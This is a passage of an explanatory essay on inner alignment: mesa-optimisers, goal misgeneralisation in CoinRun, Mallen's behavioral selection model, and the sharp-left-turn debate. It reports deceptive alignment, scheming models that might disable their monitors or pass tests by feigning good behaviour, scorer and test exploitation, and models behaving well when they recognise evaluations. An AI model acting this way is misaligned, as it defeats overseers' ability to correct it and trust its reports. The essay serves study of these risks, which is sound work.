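An improved evaluator must itself be evaluated, and so must whatever evaluates it. In mathematics, this regress can end with a formal proof. Georgiev and colleagues turned one of AlphaEvolve's constructions into a proof that the proof checker Lean could verify. Selecting for high scores cannot get a false step past a sound checker. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. The proofs for two related constructions were too hard for the system to formalise, so the researchers checked them by hand.

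For physical quantities, the regress can end with a measurement that the candidate can't influence. An engineer can calibrate an exhaust analyser with gas of a known composition, whatever software the car uses. The analyser only has to be accurate enough to tell 0.9 from 30, but somebody has to use it on the road as well as in the laboratory.

People have to judge which outcomes are worth selecting for, because no proof or instrument can settle that question. An analyser can measure nitrogen oxides, but legislators have to decide how much pollution to accept in exchange for cheaper cars. They can revise that decision as they learn more about the harm, but they will need evidence from outside the loop, because a car that meets the current limit passes whether or not the limit is too high.

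## Does selection give the learner the selector's goal?

The owner of a chain of shops can't tell from annual accounts what the managers want, just as a regulator can't tell from a laboratory test whether an engine is clean or rigged to pass. Suppose two managers make the same good profit every year. One cares about the chain. The other wants a job at head office and knows that the owner promotes people whose shops make money. As long as the owner checks the accounts, both managers run their shops in the same way.

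Selection on profit won't favour a manager who cares about the chain over one who wants promotion, or the reverse. In the Price equation, let z be 1 for the first kind of manager and 0 for the second, and let w be the number of successors a manager leaves. If both kinds leave the same number, Cov(w, z) = 0, so selection doesn't change the mix of motives. The two behave differently when the owner gives one of them control of the chain's bank account and there is no promotion left to earn.

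Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, apply the same reasoning to trained networks:

1. Selection acts on results, not on goals.
2. In the conditions where selection takes place, many different inner goals produce the same results.
3. A capable learner can reach conditions in which those goals produce different results.
4. It may then act faster than the outer loop can respond.

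If this argument is right, good results under selection don't show that the learner shares the selector's goal, even when the evaluation is perfectly accurate. The problem is therefore separate from a faulty or gamed test. The argument doesn't establish how often the goals will differ or how much harm would follow.

### Mesa-optimisers and inner alignment

The usual terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Most image classifiers aren't optimisers either. But training could produce a network that makes plans and compares them,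 and the paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below".

In Capture the Flag, engineers built the inner learner, and the program contained its reward function, whereas nobody writes down a mesa-optimiser's goal. For a mesa-optimiser, the outer loop is gradient training, which was the inner learner in most of the earlier machine-learning examples, and the outer criterion is the training objective.

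*Outer alignment* is the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what the programmers want. An owner who pays managers by sales has failed at it. *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting the mesa-optimiser's goal to match the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent earns the same reward throughout training whether its goal is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second goal would go to the furniture instead of the door.

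*Risks from Learned Optimization* also describes a more dangerous case, *deceptive alignment*, in which a network with a different goal understands the training objective and pursues it for now because doing so will help it achieve its own goal later. The manager who wants promotion is a mild human example.

A simple model explains why training might produce a planner at all. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the range of possible behaviours, and the network will face N kinds of situation that each need a different solution. Training can tune the network for each situation directly, which divides the effort by N. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that supplies x bits in whatever situation comes up. Each situation then gets

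(P − f(x))/N + x.

If P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², the best x is N/2 for the values of N used here. With 10 kinds of situation (N = 10), the search procedure supplies 5 of the 102.5 bits per situation. With 40 kinds, it supplies 20 of the 35 bits. So in this model, varied tasks favour networks that run their own search, though Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model rests on questionable assumptions. They also wrote in 2019 that no existing system produced dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that it would be hard to tell whether a network was an optimiser without a precise definition of the term.

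### Contraception and sweet foods

Human evolution is the standard example. For most of human history, a taste for sweet things led people to fruit and honey, and the energy helped them survive and have children. A desire for sex led to children more directly. These desires were more useful inner goals than "have many descendants" would have been, for the same reason that the forgetful bird ate more worms when its reward was mostly for novelty.

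People then invented ice cream, soft drinks and reliable contraception, which let them satisfy their old desires in ways that no longer increased their number of descendants. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, points out that if people wanted to spread their genes, men would offer their life savings to be sperm donors.

The butterflies at Schneider's Meadow also followed a preference that had stopped working, but other species had changed their meadow, whereas people changed their own surroundings, and did so quickly. The contraceptive pill has been on sale since about 1960, so natural selection has had two or three human generations in which to respond.

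Hubinger and colleagues also use the example, but they call it only "an evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. The example shows that a selection process can produce a learner whose goals differ from the selector's. It doesn't show how likely gradient training is to do the same, though experiments can address part of that question.

### The agents that ran past the coin

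Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

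They called this *goal misgeneralisation*. It differs from a loss of ability, such as forgetting how to jump in a new level, because the agents kept their abilities but used them to pursue a different goal.

Counting coins alone can hide the problem, because a running agent hits many coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the ordinary agent's better avoidance of lava and monsters. The ordinary agent sometimes reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it with the coin in view behind the agent.

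Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. In one, agents got a reward for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. In another, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape, so the preference for colour came from the network's own biases.

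In CoinRun, agents became far better at going for the coin when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. An agent that ignores coins still hits about half of them, so it would have lost the reward in only about 1% of levels, but that was enough to change what the agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

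These findings strongly support the claims that selection acts on results and that different goals can produce the same results. They don't show that the agents were mesa-optimisers, since "keep running right" needs no planning. The researchers, not the agents, created the new conditions by moving the coin, and they could switch the program off at any time.

### Motives that fit the same training

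Language models have a much wider range of possible motives. Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, predicts them from a single principle: a pattern of computation inside a model gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Mallen's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Three kinds of motive would all earn the highest reward:

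- A *reward-seeker* wants the reward itself, or something very close to it.
- A *schemer* wants something that only becomes possible after training, such as long-term power, and does well in training so that developers will deploy it.
- A *kludge* is a patchwork of narrow motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the user in conversation.

The three could behave identically until deployment. A kludge might then keep behaving much as before, while a schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it.

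The motive developers intend can do worse than all three. Suppose 5 of 100 tests are wrong and pass only incorrect programs. A model that tries to write correct programs passes 95, while a model that tries to pass tests passes 100. Selection then works against the intended motive, whereas in CoinRun it was neutral. One countermeasure is to tell the model during training that exploiting such tests is allowed, so that a model that follows instructions doesn't score lower.

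In Mallen's account, the motives a model ends up with depend both on selection and on how likely each motive was to begin with. If three motives start with odds of 6:3:1 and all earn the same reward, the odds after training are still 6:3:1. The starting odds depend on things like how simple a motive is for a network to represent and how many possible goals would lead to it. They also depend on *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, trained models tend to be human-like because predicting text well includes producing realistic human dialogue. Evolution had no comparable stock of human behaviour to start from. Nobody has measured the starting odds, and Mallen gives no figures for them.

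Two Anthropic models provide some evidence. According to Mallen, the company's researchers produced one that aimed to exploit its scorer in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation. A developer who tested it only by chatting would have approved it. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, rarely schemed, but it did so in some situations to protect animal welfare and in others to protect its own long-term harmlessness.

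In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen notes that models often exploit their scorers but that people seldom ask why. A general desire for reward would be much more worrying in a powerful model than a few habits that suited its training tasks, but the behaviour alone doesn't show which of the two is causing it. So the language-model evidence confirms that behaviour can differ between contexts, but it doesn't yet show how common any one motive is.

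### Does AI training resemble evolution?

Many alignment researchers have used human evolution to predict more than a difference between the learner's goals and the selector's. Nate Soares predicted a *sharp left turn*, in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while its good behaviour does not. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) replied that the human case has a special cause that AI training lacks.

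Each animal starts learning from scratch. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, but almost everything the animal learned is lost when it dies. Natural selection makes one small change to the genes in that time. Culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, Pope calculates, culture would move about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. People's abilities leapt ahead because nearly all learning had previously been lost with each generation.

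Developers train AI systems differently, putting most of their computing into one long run and keeping every update. When a model misbehaves in training, gradient descent changes the weights that produced the behaviour, whereas evolution can't edit a living brain. Pope therefore denies that the learner changes faster than the outer loop can correct it.

Pope also denies that contraception is an example of a learner taking its old goals into new conditions, because a child born today learns from today's world. Modern people and their distant ancestors are the products of separate training runs on different data, so we should expect them to behave differently.

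Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, answers that an inner process only has to be too fast for the checks on it, not billions of times faster than the outer one. Reproduction still limits culture. For example, religious orders that forbid children have stayed small. But this limit worked better when culture changed slowly. Mowshowitz also isn't reassured by the point that each person is a fresh training run. If a learner's goals depend on its data and circumstances, developers who keep changing both should expect its goals to change too.

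*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* also disputes the history, and calls Pope's account of what animals lose at death misleading. Some animals learn from each other. For example, young chimpanzees watch older ones crack nuts.

Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about what counts as evidence. Mowshowitz asks what people would have concluded if humans had turned out to care mainly about spreading their genes. They would surely have felt better about AI, so the actual outcome should make them feel worse. Pope replies that evolution's peculiar structure would have produced the actual outcome anyway. Let G be the claim that optimisation in general tends to produce such failures. Then

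odds of G afterwards = odds of G before × P(human outcome if G) / P(human outcome if not G).

If the human outcome was certain whether or not G is true, it doesn't change the odds on G. If it was certain under G but only 50% likely otherwise, even odds on G become 2 to 1 in its favour. Mowshowitz's thought experiment therefore matters only if humans could have turned out differently. Nobody can rerun human evolution to check, so the example is weak evidence on its own.

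Training models to reason at length may bring back some of the structure that Pope says is missing. Before answering, a model can write tens of thousands of words in which it tries ideas, evaluates them and drops most of them. Training may then give the whole attempt one score. This combines a fast inner process with sparse outer feedback, though even 100,000 steps per score is only about a ten-thousandth of Pope's 1.2 billion.

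A model's work on a problem differs from an animal's life in two important ways. The model starts each problem with everything that earlier training left in its weights, and developers can read and score its reasoning as well as its results. But scoring the reasoning may teach the model to write whatever scores well. Developers who avoid this for safety reasons still judge mainly by results.

### Who designs the learner

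Another reply concerns the assumption that an outer search invents the inner learner. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, expects people to design the learning algorithm themselves. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can learn to do any intellectual work.) Automated search is good at finding things that take little compute to run but are too complicated for a person to write, such as the rules for recognising a truck in a photograph. It is less suited to finding learning algorithms, which take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles.

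Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the program that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to training, and the adult to the trained network. The engineers take evolution's place, but they don't have to judge the learner by results alone, because they know how it learns and choose what it gets rewarded for. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* also argues that brains are a better comparison than evolution.

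Byrnes wrote in 2021 that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. DiscoRL has since weakened that argument, because an outer loop found its learning rule, which can compete with hand-designed ones. People still chose the form of the rule, so DiscoRL is far from a repeat of evolution.

The new comparison doesn't remove the problem of inner alignment, as Byrnes says. Cocaine triggers the brain's reward system very strongly, yet most people who know this don't want to take it. A learner that improves through reward can therefore end up wanting something other than reward. That difference is welcome in the case of cocaine, but it means that choosing the reward doesn't fully determine the learner's goal.

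In Byrnes's 2025 essay, a demigod called Ev designs humans to leave as many descendants as possible. Ev gives them a liking for sugar and a dislike of pain, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, then leaves. Ev returns to find soft drinks, hormonal birth control and drugs that people take to reduce the appetite Ev gave them. Ev is surprised despite knowing the design completely, because people have created options that the tests didn't include.

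AI developers don't have to leave a learner unsupervised for 100,000 years. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* concludes from the story that the danger comes from loose supervision, whether or not the learner learns in generations. Byrnes also describes the view of Beren Millidge, who is optimistic about supervision because people can often judge an outcome that they couldn't bring about. Someone with no idea how to make a plague can still teach a model that making one is wrong. Byrnes replies that this works only if the model has adopted the intended motive, and not a version of it that fails once the model has options nobody tested. Some models will need to find such options, since an AI chief executive, for instance, would be useless if it never came up with anything new.

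### Whether humans are a failure at all

Jacob Cannell accepts that people don't consciously try to spread their genes, but denies that the outcome was bad for the selector. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, sets the success of a typical great ape species at 1 and puts humans above 10,000. If intelligence usually made animals lose interest in reproducing, there should be ruins left by clever species that died out, and nobody has found any. (Cannell concedes that people could only be asking the question on a planet where this hadn't happened to them.)

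According to this reply, different goals need not lead to different results, because a learner can have its own goals and still serve the selector's very well.

Critics in the discussion under Cannell's essay object that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but also harms the whole group, so that once every animal has it, they all have 30% fewer offspring than before. The gene still spreads to every animal, because carriers always have more offspring than non-carriers. Measured by how common their genes become relative to others, people who could easily have more children and choose not to are failing, however many humans there are.

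Cannell answers that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans score well on any reasonable one. This is a fair reply to predictions of total failure, but it doesn't help someone who needs a learner to do a particular thing, because a measure that leaves out most of what people do will also leave out most of their departures from the goal.

Another reader in the same discussion expects selection to correct low birth rates, because people who want more children will have them. Suppose 1% of people have three children per couple, everyone else has 1.5, and children always share their parents' preference. The first group doubles relative to the second every generation and becomes half the population after 6.6 generations, or about 200 years. Selection does correct the birth rate, but birth control took only decades to spread, and another invention could change the conditions again before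 the correction was complete.

Some inherited goals have held up better under change than the taste for sugar. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* observes that people still recognise and pursue status, whether it comes from money, technical skill or military success. They do so in a world very unlike the one in which the desire evolved. This doesn't show that status still leads to more children, which is what selection acts on.

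### Three inner learners in current AI systems

Much of the dispute depends on which process people call the learner. Current AI systems contain at least three candidates, and the outer loop above each has its own speed and sources of information.

| Inner learner | Outer loop | How often it acts | What it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any planning process in the network's weights | Gradient training | Seconds to minutes | Outputs, their scores, and each weight's effect on them |
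| Adaptation within a conversation | Training on many conversations | At the end of an attempt in training, often months later in use | The text, and sometimes only one score |
| Gradient training itself | Developers who test and revise | Days to months | Tests, samples of use, some measurements inside the network |

Pope's reply works well for a planning process in the weights while training lasts, because a bad action can lead to a correction before the model has done much else. But gradient descent, the outer loop here, stops when training ends, and it adjusts each weight only according to how that weight affects the score. If two goals lead to the same score, it has no basis for changing either. It also can't correct a mistake that appears only in conditions missing from training.

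Within a conversation, a model can pick up a task, learn from an error message and revise its plan without any change to its weights. In the discussion under Pope's essay, one reader doubts that such learning can match what weight changes can do, while another replies that developers can usually train its results into the weights later. In use, an agent may take thousands of actions before anyone looks at them. A monitoring program can stop it at once, but that doesn't change what the next copy will do.

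Some learning can outlast a conversation without a gradient step. If many copies of a model share a memory, the notes that later copies read and repeat will spread, whether or not the developers would approve of them. Mallen adds in a follow-up that a model may change its goals by reflecting on them, which the selection model leaves out and which might matter most. A commenter on Mallen's first essay points out that models that keep learning in use would complicate the analysis further, because selection would have no clear end.

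The developers' cycle is the slowest outer loop, but it can use the most varied evidence. For instance, developers can credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker will accept and reveal itself, but a schemer that wants to be deployed will refuse, as a well-behaved model would.

Such tests can therefore change the mix of bad models that pass. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 80 have the intended motives, 15 are reward-seekers and 5 are schemers. If the tests remove 90% of the reward-seekers, 10% of the schemers and none of the good models, then on average 80 good models, 1.5 reward-seekers and 4.5 schemers remain. The share of bad models has fallen from 20% to 7%, but schemers have gone from a quarter of the bad models to three quarters.

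Repeated revision also makes the tests less reliable. If developers keep adjusting training until a model passes, the model may learn to behave well when it recognises an evaluation. Mallen thinks this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

Measurements inside the network could let developers select on something closer to the model's goal, which would weaken the argument's first step. A model has much less control over its internal activations than over what it writes. But Mallen warns that such measurements may be unreliable, and that training against them could change the measurements without changing the model's motive.
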